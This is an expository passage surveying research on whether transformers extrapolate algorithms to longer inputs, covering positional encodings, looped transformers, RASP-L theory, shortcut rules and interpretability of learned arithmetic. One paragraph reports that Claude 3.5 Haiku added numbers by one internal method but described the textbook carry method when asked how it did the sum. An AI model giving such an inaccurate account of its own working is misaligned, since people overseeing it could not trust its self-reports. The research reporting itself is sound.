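A transformer combines tokens by taking weighted averages, and an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The positional encoding supplies the order. In the simplest version, the network learns a separate list of numbers for each position and adds it to the token there. If no training text is longer than 40 tokens, training never adjusts the list for position 41, which keeps its random starting values. Marcus's copying network failed for a similar reason. Training never changed the connections from its last input unit.

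Zhou and colleagues removed this problem by packing many examples into each training text and shifting the text at random, so that training covered every position. Their transformers still did no better than chance at ordinary addition when the sums were only five tokens longer than those in training.

The distance between matching digits is a likely reason. In 478+256, the two hundreds digits are four tokens apart. A network trained on sums of up to 8 digits has never had to combine digits more than nine tokens apart, but in a 50-digit sum, matching digits are 51 tokens apart.

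In *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026), Nevermann and Gros tested distance separately. They kept every text at 256 tokens and had transformers copy ten tokens after a delay. Training used delays of 15 to 25 tokens, and the tests used shorter and longer ones. They compared three designs:

- RoPE, the standard encoding in large language models, which rotates the network's internal numbers by an angle that depends on position.
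- ALiBi, which gives distant tokens less weight.
- No positional encoding at all.

All three did well at the trained delays. At other delays, RoPE did worst and the network with no position encoding did best. That network can still partly work out token order because each position has access only to earlier ones. Scoring was more lenient than exact match because the networks received the correct earlier tokens before each prediction. In Gokul and Meher's paper-folding task, however, RoPE accounted for most of the extrapolation.

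### Labels for the columns

If the difficulty is finding the right digits, the experimenter can label them. Zhou and colleagues did this with letters they call index hints, similar to those in their parity format. The question 478+256 becomes a4b7c8+a2b5c6, and the network writes the answer backwards as c4b3a7. To work out the digit after b, the network looks for the other two b's, so it doesn't have to count positions.

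When the answer was written backwards, the network solved 50-digit sums perfectly in most training runs once the training sums had more than 40 digits, even when a carry ran through every column. When the answer was written in the usual order, the hints were enough for the network to extrapolate on random sums, where carries are short, but not on sums with long carries. Zhou and colleagues then chose training sums in which long carries were as common as short ones, and the network extrapolated on sums with long carries too. The network and the format stayed the same, so this improvement came from the training data.

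Other researchers moved the labels from the text into the positional encoding. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (McLeish et al., 2024) introduced Abacus embeddings, which mark each digit's place within its own number. *Position Coupling* (Cho, Cha et al., 2024) gave the same position label to digits with the same place value in the two numbers and the answer.

| Method | Longest sums in training | Good results up to |
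|---|---|---|
| Index hints, answer backwards | just over 40 digits | 50 digits |
| Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | 100 digits and beyond |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits |

The Abacus result depends on starting the digits' position labels at a random number during training, by default up to 100. A sum with 20 digits would normally train only the first 20 labels, but the random starts extended training to labels up to about 120, although no single sum was that long. The network can therefore extrapolate to longer sums, but McLeish and colleagues acknowledge that it can't go beyond the labels it was trained on.

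Cho and colleagues also proved that a one-layer transformer with coupled positions can add very long numbers, up to a length that grows exponentially with the size of the vector that represents each token. This shows how much of the difficulty of addition for a transformer lies in lining up the digits. The network still has to learn the single-column sums and the carry, but a person has already specified which digits belong together. The method also worked for multiplying a long number by a two-digit one and for some tasks laid out in more than one dimension, but a person has to decide which tokens should share a label for each new task.

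A child taught to write one number under the other gets the same help, but can later decide to line up other things in columns.

### One block, many passes

Another way to help is to let the network work for longer on longer inputs, as Bansal and colleagues did with their repeated block. Fan, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization*, built a transformer on the same plan. If H(t) is the network's internal state after t passes, then

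H(t) = Block(H(t−1) + H(0)),

where H(0) is the original input, added again on every pass as in the maze networks with recall. The design uses no positional encoding, and the experimenter can change the number of passes.

The network needs some way to determine when to stop. A simple rule is to run one pass per digit, but this gives the network part of the algorithm, namely how many steps the school method takes.

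In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo and colleagues compared this rule with two others. One rule chose the number of passes at random during training, within five of the input length. The other had a small extra part of the network learn when to stop. All networks trained below length 20, and the tests ran from 20 to 60. These are the average percentages of entirely correct answers when each network used its own stopping rule:

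| Task | One pass per symbol | Random, within five | Learned stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary addition | 14.3 | 29.6 | 39.2 |
| Strings of nested brackets | 34.2 | 85.4 | 93.2 |
| Listing the distinct symbols | 64.5 | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| Copying | 43.8 | 54.4 | 41.3 |

The researchers also trained two ordinary transformers on addition, one with 3 layers to match the looped block's parameter count and one with 60 layers to provide more computation. Both learned the short sums but failed once sums got slightly longer than those in training. The looped networks all did about equally well on short sums. On longer ones, the best did much better than the ordinary transformers, but others with the same design failed just as early, so the loop made extrapolation possible but didn't guarantee it.

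Kuo and colleagues trace the variation to the fixed link between length and number of passes. A network that always stops after n passes can learn a calculation that is right only at pass n. Random stopping requires it to be right at nearby passes too. This made the results more consistent, but consistent results weren't always accurate. On copying, learned stopping gave the most consistent results and the lowest accuracy in the table.

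A network can also extrapolate with a rule that is slightly wrong. In *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a simplified looped transformer to identify which pairs of points in a graph are connected. During training, it made three passes on graphs made of separate four-point chains. On 16-point chains, it classified every pair correctly after six passes but made mistakes after fewer or more.

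The researchers could explain this exactly. In their model, the state after t passes is

H(t) = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) × (P^(3^t) − E).

P is a table that spreads information from each point to its neighbours. Each pass cubes P, so the information travels much further. E is a table with the same value for every pair, so it contains no information about the links. Ideally γ would be 1, but three passes don't spread the information quite far enough, so training makes γ slightly less than 1 to compensate.

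If γ were 0.99, the useful part would keep 88% of its strength after three passes, about 2.6% after six and almost nothing after seven. With enough passes, every pair looks connected. A network that had learned the correct procedure would still give the right answer after extra passes, so this network's success on chains four times as long doesn't show that it learned the procedure. The proof applies to a transformer without several standard components, and other looped networks may fail for different reasons. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) likewise reports that looped transformers can extrapolate without representing every intermediate state.

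### Copying, and programs a transformer can run

Zhou and colleagues wanted to predict which tasks an ordinary transformer would extrapolate on without special help. They wrote programs in RASP-L, the language they also used to judge scratchpads. Each line needs at most one transformer layer, and programs have no loops. A program may compare two positions or move to the next one, but it may not do arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input. They excluded this arithmetic because they doubted that an encoding learned for 20 positions would support it at 50.

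According to their conjecture, a transformer is likely to extrapolate under three conditions:

- A single transformer can produce the correct next token at every length.
- A simple RASP-L program can do so too.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

Copying shows how the conjecture works. Suppose the input is a c d b, with no repeated symbols. After writing c, the network can find c in the input and write the symbol that follows it, d. This short program works for inputs of any length. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 40 distinct symbols copied sequences of 50 perfectly.

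Now suppose the input is a b a a b. After the network writes the first a, there are three a's in the input it could match, followed by b, a and b, so matching alone doesn't determine which symbol to copy next. Matching the last three symbols instead of one would help with short strings, but two symbols form only eight different triples, so a string of 50 contains many repeats. The network has to keep track of its exact position, which RASP-L doesn't allow, and the transformers failed on longer strings.

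A transformer has to look up a symbol for the first task and count for the second, though a person would probably regard them as the same task.

The conjecture fitted the results on all seven tasks in the main experiments. Transformers extrapolated on counting from one number to another, finding the most frequent symbol, sorting, and copying distinct symbols. They failed on addition, parity and copying repeated symbols. The third condition also mattered, because transformers trained to count at only one length didn't extrapolate at all. Zhao and colleagues' letter models, which trained only on four-letter strings, had failed in the same way.

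Zhou and colleagues used only seven tasks, though, and chose them by hand. They classed a task as hard if they couldn't write a simple program for it, but they could have missed one. They claim only that the program helps predict what the network will do, not that the network contains it.

### From conjecture to theorem

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang et al., 2024) made the informal idea of a simple program exact by using C-RASP, a related language whose programs count the earlier positions that meet some condition and compare the counts. The paper proved that if a C-RASP program solves a task, transformers trained on long enough inputs will extrapolate on it.

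The theorem assumes that any positional signal repeats at regular intervals, that any other effect of position reaches back only a fixed distance and works the same way everywhere, and that the network calculates with a limited number of digits. Most importantly, it assumes an idealised kind of learning. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains, a series of transformers trains on longer and longer inputs and settles on one algorithm. Real training does not guarantee that this will happen.

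The predictions have also held up fairly well in real training. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) tested a range of tasks and reports that those with C-RASP programs extrapolated. Results were worse on some tasks that transformers can perform in principle but that have no such program. Under the same framework, general copying is unlikely to extrapolate, although one can build a transformer that copies every string up to any chosen length.

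The theorem doesn't tell an experimenter how long the training inputs must be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first bounds. They consider two idealised one-layer transformers, such as the trained network and a perfect one, that agree to within ε on every input up to length N. The two will then roughly agree at all lengths if N is of the order of the larger of

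2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ²/ε².

Here p is the number of bits of precision, and γ is now the smallest gap between two attention scores. L measures the size of the weights, Δ is the interval at which the positional signal repeats, |Σ| is the number of different symbols, and τ is how far back local effects reach.

The proof replaces each long input with a short one that the network treats almost identically. On long inputs, this kind of transformer averages over the tokens with the highest attention score, so only their proportions matter, and a string with 6,000 a's and 4,000 b's has nearly the same effect as one with six a's and four b's. This helps explain why counting extrapolates more easily than copying, since proportions don't determine the order of the symbols.

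Going from binary to decimal digits multiplies the second expression by 5⁶, or 15,625. However, the bound is a loose guarantee, and a real network may need far less than it allows. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) states that no general method can calculate the required training length for every C-RASP task, but still describes the C-RASP framework as the most predictive one available.

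A yes-or-no test also can't rank tasks that all have a solution. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) examines what fraction of a one-layer transformer's possible settings solve a task on every input of a given length. It compares two tasks that depend on position with two that depend on counting. Trained networks tested at ten times the training length were less accurate on tasks where this fraction shrank faster as inputs got longer, which left a smaller share of correct settings for training to find.

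### Tasks that nobody picked by hand

Cheng (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington, tested Zhou and colleagues' conjecture on a much wider range of tasks. A computer combined RASP-L operations into 1,382 programs and kept only the shortest program for each task. Cheng trained transformers on 137 of these tasks, all using strings of 0s and 1s. They were almost perfect within the training range and scored close to zero on longer strings. (The thesis describes the training lengths as 21 to 30, but its results treat lengths up to 20 as the training range.)

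Some of these failures occurred only because the transformer didn't stop writing at the right point. On the most-frequent-symbol task, it scored 92% on inputs of 91 to 100 symbols when it had to write the symbol once, but 0% when it had to write the symbol once for every input symbol. That score rose to 90% when Cheng cut the answer off at the right length, but the same correction helped little on most of the other tasks.

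Cheng concludes that the evidence doesn't support the conjecture. That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the conjecture is about programs that produce the next token, while Cheng's programs turn a whole input into a whole output of the same length. For example, the shortest program of Cheng's kind returns the input unchanged. For a transformer writing one token at a time, this is copying with two repeated symbols, and Zhou and colleagues had already predicted that transformers would fail at this task and found that they did. Cheng acknowledges the difference and says that the next-token programs couldn't be generated automatically.

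One result in Cheng's thesis is harder to explain away. Inserting distinct words into the strings as markers didn't improve the transformers' accuracy, though it should have helped them keep their place, much as index hints do. The conjecture may be right about next-token programs, but it has not yet passed a test on a large set of tasks chosen without regard to the outcome.

### A transformer with 280 parameters

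The most extreme case of built-in structure is also one of the most successful. Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, trained tiny networks to evaluate nested expressions. In ((1 OR 0) AND (NOT 0)), which has depth 2, the network first evaluates both inner brackets, which gives (1 AND 1), and then the outer one, which gives 1.

The networks trained only on depths 1 and 2, but they solved all 100 test problems at each depth from 3 to 30.

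| Task | Parameters | Longest test input | Successful training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false logic | 280 | 7,441 tokens | 9 of 10 |
| Arithmetic, keeping only the last digit | 924 | 18,085 tokens | 10 of 10 |
| Operations on short lists of digits | 4,416 | 41,389 tokens | 9 of 10 |

These results are remarkable, but the design contains most of the algorithm. The positional encoding keeps a running count of brackets and picks out the deepest ones. Attention works only inside each of these. The network replaces each of them with its value, leaves everything else unchanged, and repeats until no brackets remain.

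The network still had to learn from training which symbols open and close a bracket, which symbols to combine, and what each operation does. For logic, the operations amount to eight facts if the order of the inputs doesn't matter: three each for AND and OR, and two for NOT. Before training any networks, Ito and colleagues set the parameters by hand and proved that the resulting network is correct at every depth.

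Brackets alone don't make the problem easy. Standard looped transformers got the same training, and the researchers also gave them the number of passes to make. Their accuracy on logic problems still fell from at least 98% at depth 2 to between 50% and 61% at depth 3, where guessing would get 50%. The comparison changes several parts of the design at once, so it doesn't show which part matters most.

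The same design also limits the network. It needs every bracket written out, and each operation can have at most three inputs. The network can evaluate expressions 15 times deeper than any it trained on, but Ito and colleagues say it doesn't directly support long addition with carrying.

### What a fair test would hold fixed

A result shouldn't be dismissed just because it relies on built-in structure, since every network needs some to learn. Shortcuts can fit the training data as well as the real rule does, so a network learns the real rule only if something in its design or training favours it. Ordinary transformers have such biases too, and the RASP-L conjecture is an attempt to describe them.

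How specific the structure is matters more. Applying the same rule everywhere helps with a wide range of problems, whereas giving matching digits the same label helps with arithmetic and a few similar tasks. The labels also require someone who already understands the task. Chollet's discount for parts prepared in advance should therefore be larger for these labels.

A fair test would therefore fix the design before anyone chose the tasks. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) partly meets this standard by using one small transformer, with the same positional encoding, for every task in one of its experiments. The input format should also stay fixed, because index hints in the text give the network much the same information as labels in the positional encoding. Banning special encodings would achieve little if experimenters could still add hints.

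Comparisons between designs also need more than one size of network. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) tested four transformers, which all scored 100% on strings of up to 12 symbols. The three smaller ones, with up to 58,401 parameters, fell to near chance by length 50, but the largest, with 165,953, was perfect up to length 1,000. A cellular automaton, in which each cell repeatedly updates itself from its neighbours, also extrapolated, with only 18,658 parameters. Tests of only the three smaller transformers might have suggested that transformers can't extrapolate on this task, when the largest one could, with about nine times as many parameters as the automaton.

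Such a test could show that a design extrapolates on tasks its designers hadn't planned for, but it wouldn't show that a network can find a useful structure for itself, as a person does when they decide to work out a long sum by writing one number under the other. Ito and colleagues leave this problem to future work, since their network relies on brackets to mark where each part of the calculation begins and ends.

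## Whether the trained network runs the algorithm or a shortcut

A network can have a suitable architecture, pass a test on much longer inputs than those in training, and still compute something other than the intended algorithm. Researchers check for this by testing the network on inputs where a plausible wrong rule would fail, and by analyzing its weights and activations to work out what it computes.

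### A shorter rule with the same answers

Suppose a network has to recognise strings made of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s, such as 01, 0011 and 000111. It trains on every string of up to four symbols. Of these, only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else is right on all the training data, but it wrongly rejects 000111 and every longer string of that kind. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to illustrate a formal definition of a shortcut.

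Let f* be the intended rule, X the set of training inputs, and |r| the number of bits needed to describe a rule r. Then r is a shortcut if

r(x) = f*(x) for every x in X, and |r| < |f*|.

Since |r| depends only on what the rule computes, a rule shorter than the right one must compute something different, so it gives a wrong answer to at least one input outside training. The everyday sense of "shortcut" also covers wrong rules that are longer than the right one.

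Learning methods tend to favour short rules, usually for good reason. If a rule fits n random training examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

(|r| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n.

A rule that can be written in 100 bits and fits 10,000 examples has an error rate below 0.73%, with 95% confidence. But this bound covers only inputs from the same source as the examples. On those inputs, a shortcut has a lower error bound than the true rule because it is shorter. An idealised learner that always picks the shortest rule that fits the examples will never pick the true rule if a shortcut also fits.

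To see whether real networks behave like this, the researchers trained small transformers to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step, which gives 4, then 6, then 7. Some, trained on ordinary chains of thought, had access to all the earlier working. Others, called recursive models, had access only to the subproblem they were solving. The researchers planted shortcuts by making some incidental feature of the full working always agree with the answer during training, but no longer in the test.

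In one version, the answer always matched a value planted deep in the working. The ordinary models scored 100% while the match held. Once it didn't, they scored 7.0%, and 92.7% of their answers were the planted value. In another version, the cue was whether the answer came at an odd or even position in the text, and the ordinary models followed it 90.3% of the time. The recursive models, which had no access to these cues, scored 87.3% and 99.7% in the same two tests.

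Ordinary models also failed without planted cues. Their accuracy fell from 99.6% on the longest problems in the training range to 24.5% when the working was 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as the training limit. The recursive models still scored 99.3% on those longer problems. Showing the model only the current subproblem resembles the inductive scratchpad of Abbe and colleagues, and it seems to help for the same reason.

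Suppose a model with access to all the working has found a rule shorter than any fitting rule that uses only the current subproblem. Yang, Li and colleagues also prove that such a model gets some subproblem right inside a training example but wrong on its own. For example, it might write 6 for square(4) in the middle of the expression above but 3 when given only square(4). This makes shortcuts easier to catch, because an experimenter can test for the mismatch without using longer inputs.

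The definition depends on how one measures description length, and nobody knows exactly which rules are short for a transformer. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) uses "shortcut" differently, to mean computing a result in far fewer successive steps than the usual procedure takes. Hardware adders do this and are always right, so a shortcut in this sense is not necessarily a flaw. However, the transformers' shortcuts did fail on longer inputs, even when random shifts during training had exposed them to every position in the test.

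### Carries that random sums almost never contain

In *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU*, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) tested the Neural GPU, a network that applies the same convolutional layers repeatedly, more times for longer inputs. After training on 20-digit numbers, it got more than 99% of much longer random sums entirely right.

A decimal column passes on an incoming carry only one time in ten, so fewer than one in a million random 100-digit sums contain a carry that passes through eight columns in a row. When Price and colleagues deliberately tested sums with long carries, most of their networks became unreliable once the carry ran past about six digits. In binary, where a column passes on a carry half the time, the limit was about 20 digits.

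Adding long carries to the training data raised the limit but did not remove it. The training numbers had only 20 digits, so no carry could be longer than that, and the networks then usually handled carries of 20 digits but not 30.

The researchers also trained 1,121 networks on decimal addition, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. For each network, they measured how long a carry had to be before more than half the answers were wrong. The limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks and at least 33 digits for 5.5%. Hardly any fell in between, which suggests that training tends to find one of two quite different solutions. This doesn't fit well with the view that generalisation is purely a matter of degree. Even the best network failed beyond 112 digits, and Price and colleagues estimate very roughly that it would take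 200 million training runs to find one that could handle 1,000.

A network with an error rate below 1% when multiplying random 100-digit numbers could multiply 2 by 2, but failed when each 2 had 99 zeros in front of it. One network got 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits wrong when they were padded this way. Different networks failed on different padded pairs, so averaging their answers could fix these errors, but not the errors on long carries, which all the networks made.

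These results show that the networks had not learned addition or multiplication for all inputs. But the method depends on guessing in advance which wrong rule a network is likely to have learned. Long carries are an obvious test for addition, but it is less obvious which mazes or lists would expose a network that has learned a strange rule.

### Ten networks with the same training score

Transformers vary between training runs too. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 25 million parameters to add numbers of up to 40 digits. They wrote the numbers backwards, added index hints, and used a positional encoding called FIRE, which learns how much weight to give tokens at different distances. They also assigned positions at random from a wide range. The best of ten networks correctly solved more than 98%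 of additions with 100-digit numbers.

All ten networks had nearly zero training error and perfect accuracy within the training range, but their accuracy on longer sums differed greatly. Changing the order of the training examples could change the result even when the starting weights were the same, although some starting weights did well in any order. Accuracy on long sums also rose and fell during training, sometimes jumping while accuracy on short sums stayed the same.

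So we can't tell from anything in the training range which run will extrapolate. Choosing the best of ten runs by their scores on 100-digit sums requires the correct answers to those sums.

Making the networks larger did not solve the problem. With FIRE, a network with 268 million parameters did worse on 100-digit sums than one with 5 million, which reached 80%. Scaling laws predict a model's average error from its size and training data. According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), they may do this well but fail to predict length generalization.

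The FIRE networks' mistakes look more like slips than the result of a wrong rule. Excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the wrong answers had a single wrong digit, and on average the errors were spread fairly evenly along the number. Errors were about as common with a carry as without, so Zhou, Alon and colleagues conclude that carries are not a major obstacle. But they drew the test numbers at random, and the Neural GPUs also did well on random sums, so the analysis is weak evidence about how the networks handle a carry that runs through fifty columns.

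### Carrying at nine instead of ten

Changing the rule tests something else again. These are the percentages of two-digit sums that GPT-4 got right in the 2023 experiments of Wu and colleagues:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 82.3 | 23.4 | 100.0 | 38.4 | 63.0 |
| Step by step | 60.2 | 38.6 | 98.2 | 56.5 | 74.0 |
| Step by step, after 16 worked examples | 99.9 | 88.4 | 99.9 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

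Without examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, although those are closer to 10. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16, so these probably appear more often in its training text. GPT-4 gave the right next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so not knowing the rule explains only part of the gap.

GPT-4's result in base 9 doesn't show that it had learned a shortcut for addition. Column addition in base 9 has 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 different steps, counting each pair of digits with and without a carry, and only the 81 in which the column total is 8 or less are the same as in base 10. A network that had learned base-10 addition perfectly, and still used its base-10 table of digit sums, would get the other 81 wrong. That network runs the algorithm if the intended rule is "add in base 10", but if the rule is "add in whatever base the question names", it has a shortcut that works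 only in base 10.

Changed rules are therefore a better test of whether a model can separate a procedure from the facts it normally uses. The 16 examples raised GPT-4's base-9 accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%, which suggests that it could separate the two to some extent, though the improvement was levelling off.

The same pattern appeared outside arithmetic. Wu and colleagues invented a version of Python that numbers the items of a list from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 correctly predicted the results of 73.5% of programs in ordinary Python, but only 24.8% in the new version. It also judged whether four-move chess openings were legal. Its accuracy fell from 87.8% to 53.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the knights and bishops swapped starting positions.

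Some of the changed tasks may be inherently a little harder. Base-9 sums have slightly more digits on average, and base 11 needs an extra digit symbol. Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better on the normal tasks mostly did better on the changed ones, which they take as a sign of some transferable reasoning. They think the same model can both reason and recite, to different degrees.

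### A clock with 113 hours

Researchers can also find out which rule a network uses by examining its internal workings. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) does this for a one-layer transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 55 + 71 is 13, because the sum, 126, is 13 more than 113.

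The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On a clock with 113 hours, each hour is 360/113 ≈ 3.186 degrees. The number 55 becomes about 175.2 degrees and 71 becomes 226.2 degrees, which makes 401.4 degrees together. A full turn changes nothing, so this is the same as 41.4 degrees, the angle for 13. The network stores each angle as a sine and a cosine, and combines them with identities from school trigonometry such as

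cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B.

It then scores each possible answer c by how close its angle is to A + B, using the cosine of the difference. With this clock alone, the right answer, 13, would score 1 and 14 would score 0.998, which leaves little margin for error. So the network uses several clocks that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. On one that turns 40 times as fast, for example, 14 is 127 degrees away from 13 and scores −0.61.

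Few people would have guessed this method from the network's answers. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes later work in which transformers trained on the same task learned either this "Clock" method or a less familiar one called "Pizza", both of which give correct answers.

At first the network memorised. It got all the training sums right, but its accuracy on other sums stayed low and rose sharply only much later, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues tracked the trigonometric method by removing either the frequencies it relied on or all the others, then measuring the network's error. Both errors changed steadily before the jump, so the general method was already developing while low test accuracy still suggested pure memorisation.

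*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay in generalisation to interference from memorised answers, which act as noise that hides the general method until training removes them. For a while, the network contains both the memorised answers and the general method.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the change a move from rote memorisation to principled understanding. That seems fair for this task, but the task has only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs, all the same length, so the experiment can't test extrapolation. The size of each hour is also built into the network. On a clock with 114 hours, every angle except the one for 0 would be different, and the network would have to learn the new ones.

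### How a language model adds 36 and 59

A schoolchild can add numbers of any length by using the same method in each column, but a network that learns addition may not work this way. *Clustering and Alignment* cites work by Quirke and Barez, who found that transformers split multi-digit addition into separate streams for the digits, with different methods at different positions. If a network has learned a separate method for each position, there is no obvious reason for it to have one for a position it never trained on.

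Researchers have given apparently conflicting accounts of how large language models add. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". For example, one neuron makes the answers 5, 05 and 005 more likely, and they classify it partly as a heuristic for results between 4 and 6. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that the models use a method closer to the one in the modular-addition network.

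The two accounts may be compatible. A clock that goes round once every ten numbers is in the same position for 5, 15 and 95, so a single neuron connected to it might look like a heuristic for answers that end in 5. Whether the whole counts as an algorithm depends on how well the parts work together, and whether they still do for larger numbers.

For example, Anthropic traced in 2025 how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Combining the two gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

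The mismatch weakens Chan's argument that language models' ability to explain an algorithm is evidence that they understand the problem. A model can evidently repeat the textbook explanation while computing the answer in another way. However, the tracing concerned an answer given without written working, and a model that writes out every column may well use what it has written.

The pathways Anthropic found are a reasonable way to add small numbers. If the last digit of the sum is 5, the candidates are 85, 95, 105 and so on, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is enough to pick the right one. For two 50-digit numbers, though, an estimate that close would have to get nearly every digit right, and the last digit would add almost no information. The mechanism can therefore be correct on all two-digit sums and useless on long ones, even if each part still works as before.

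### When a correct lookup goes astray

A mechanism can also stop working properly outside the training range. *Attend or Perish* (Spiegel, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) introduces AttentionSpan, a benchmark for studying this. It generates unlimited problems with new lengths, value ranges or kinds of input. For each output token, it lists the earlier tokens that a correct procedure needs.

They fine-tuned small versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Google's Gemma 3, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Within the training range, accuracy was at least 86%, except for Qwen's 56% on multiplication and 76% on translating symbols. Beyond it, the percentages of entirely correct answers were:

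| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1–4 digits | 5–10 digits | 1.6 | 44.8 | 2.6 |
| Multiplication | 1–3 digits | 4–6 digits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversing a string | 1–10 characters | 11–50 characters | 53.8 | 21.8 | 6.0 |
| Translating symbols with a table | 5 symbols | 10–20 symbols | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Tracking bits in memory | 10 commands | 11–100 commands | 99.2 | 88.5 | 90.1 |

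The translation test also used larger tables, so length was not the only thing that made it difficult. Many wrong answers were mostly right. On the longer additions, Llama got 65% of the tokens right but almost none of the sums.

Spiegel and colleagues then looked at attention heads, the parts of a transformer that set how much weight each earlier token gets. When Llama and Qwen reversed strings of lengths within the training range, some heads concentrated on the correct character to copy next. On longer strings, these heads still concentrated on particular characters, but often on distant ones unrelated to the next output. The researchers suspect the positional encoding is the cause, because longer strings involve distances that never occurred in training.

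To test whether this caused the errors, they took the attention heads that had given the most weight to the right tokens on short inputs and increased that weight on long ones. Accuracy rose by up to 90 percentage points, which is much stronger evidence of a cause than a correlation between attention and errors. The result also shows that much of the rest of the network still worked on long inputs.

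However, the intervention gave the model a lot of help. Finding the next character is nearly the whole task of reversing a string, and the researchers adjusted the settings to get the largest improvement. The experiment therefore identifies what went wrong but doesn't show that the model could have corrected it. Spiegel and colleagues also point out that a network can give some attention to irrelevant tokens and still compute the right answer, so such attention doesn't prove that the network has the wrong algorithm.

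Anyone who had inspected these heads only on strings of up to ten characters would have found a correct lookup, but couldn't have learned how the same weights would behave at distance 40. The trigonometric method has a similar weakness if the numbers can grow. Neighbouring numbers are 3.2 degrees apart on a clock with 113 hours but only 0.00036 degrees apart on one with a million, so a network with limited precision would eventually confuse them unless it also had suitable faster clocks.

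Testing a network's answers and tracing its internal computation can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A failed sum can show that a network doesn't add correctly on every input, but it doesn't reveal which rule the network uses, and any number of correct sums leaves other inputs untested. Tracing can reveal the rule for the inputs that researchers trace and suggest where to look for failures. To know that the same rule holds at every length, researchers would have to show that none of its parts depends on length or runs out of precision. Yang, Huang and colleagues came close to this kind of analysis for their simplified looped transformer, with a formula that showed how extra passes would ruin its correct answers. The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku is much less complete and provides little evidence about sums of a thousand digits.

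## Whether practice at executing algorithms improves other reasoning

To find out whether practice at one task helps with another, researchers train a network on the first and test it on the second. They call any resulting improvement on the second task transfer. Transfer is the most direct evidence on whether a skill is general, because a skill specific to one task should produce none. How much the tasks differ also matters, since learning to subtract might help with addition but not with following a legal argument.

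### Thirty algorithms in one network

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, 2022) provides a common set of algorithms for such work. CLRS stands for Cormen, Leiserson, Rivest and Stein, who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. From the 94 algorithms and data structures in the book, the researchers chose 30, including methods for sorting, searching, matching strings and finding shortest paths. They left out tasks whose answer is a number, such as long addition, because networks represent numbers in different ways, which would make scores hard to compare.

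Every problem is a graph, a set of points with links between them. In sorting, each item in the list is a point, and the network has to link it to the item before it in sorted order. The data also include the algorithm's intermediate states, called "hints", which work much like a scratchpad.

Veličković and colleagues argue that a general reasoner would probably need to be able to reproduce these algorithms, because computer scientists use a fairly small number of algorithms (the textbook has about 100) to solve a vast range of problems. They also note that algorithms share subroutines in known ways, so researchers can measure whether a network reuses what it has learned. But Fodor's objection to benchmarks implies that a system can reproduce textbook algorithms without being a general reasoner.

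Ibarz, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Neural Algorithmic Learner*, trained one network on all 30 algorithms. A shared processor computes one step at a time, with each point collecting messages from all the others. Each algorithm has its own small components that translate the problem into a common format and read off the answer. The researchers trained the network on problems with up to 16 points and tested it on problems with 64. On average, it matched specialist networks that had each learned a single algorithm, and on several tasks it beat the specialist at the larger size.

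The generalist model shows that one set of weights can learn 30 quite different algorithms, but it is much weaker evidence of transfer. If it only matches the specialist models, each trained on one algorithm, on average and beats them on several tasks, it must do worse on others, so practice at 29 other algorithms brought no overall gain. All 30 algorithms were also in the training data, so the experiment couldn't show whether knowing 29 makes the thirtieth easier to learn.

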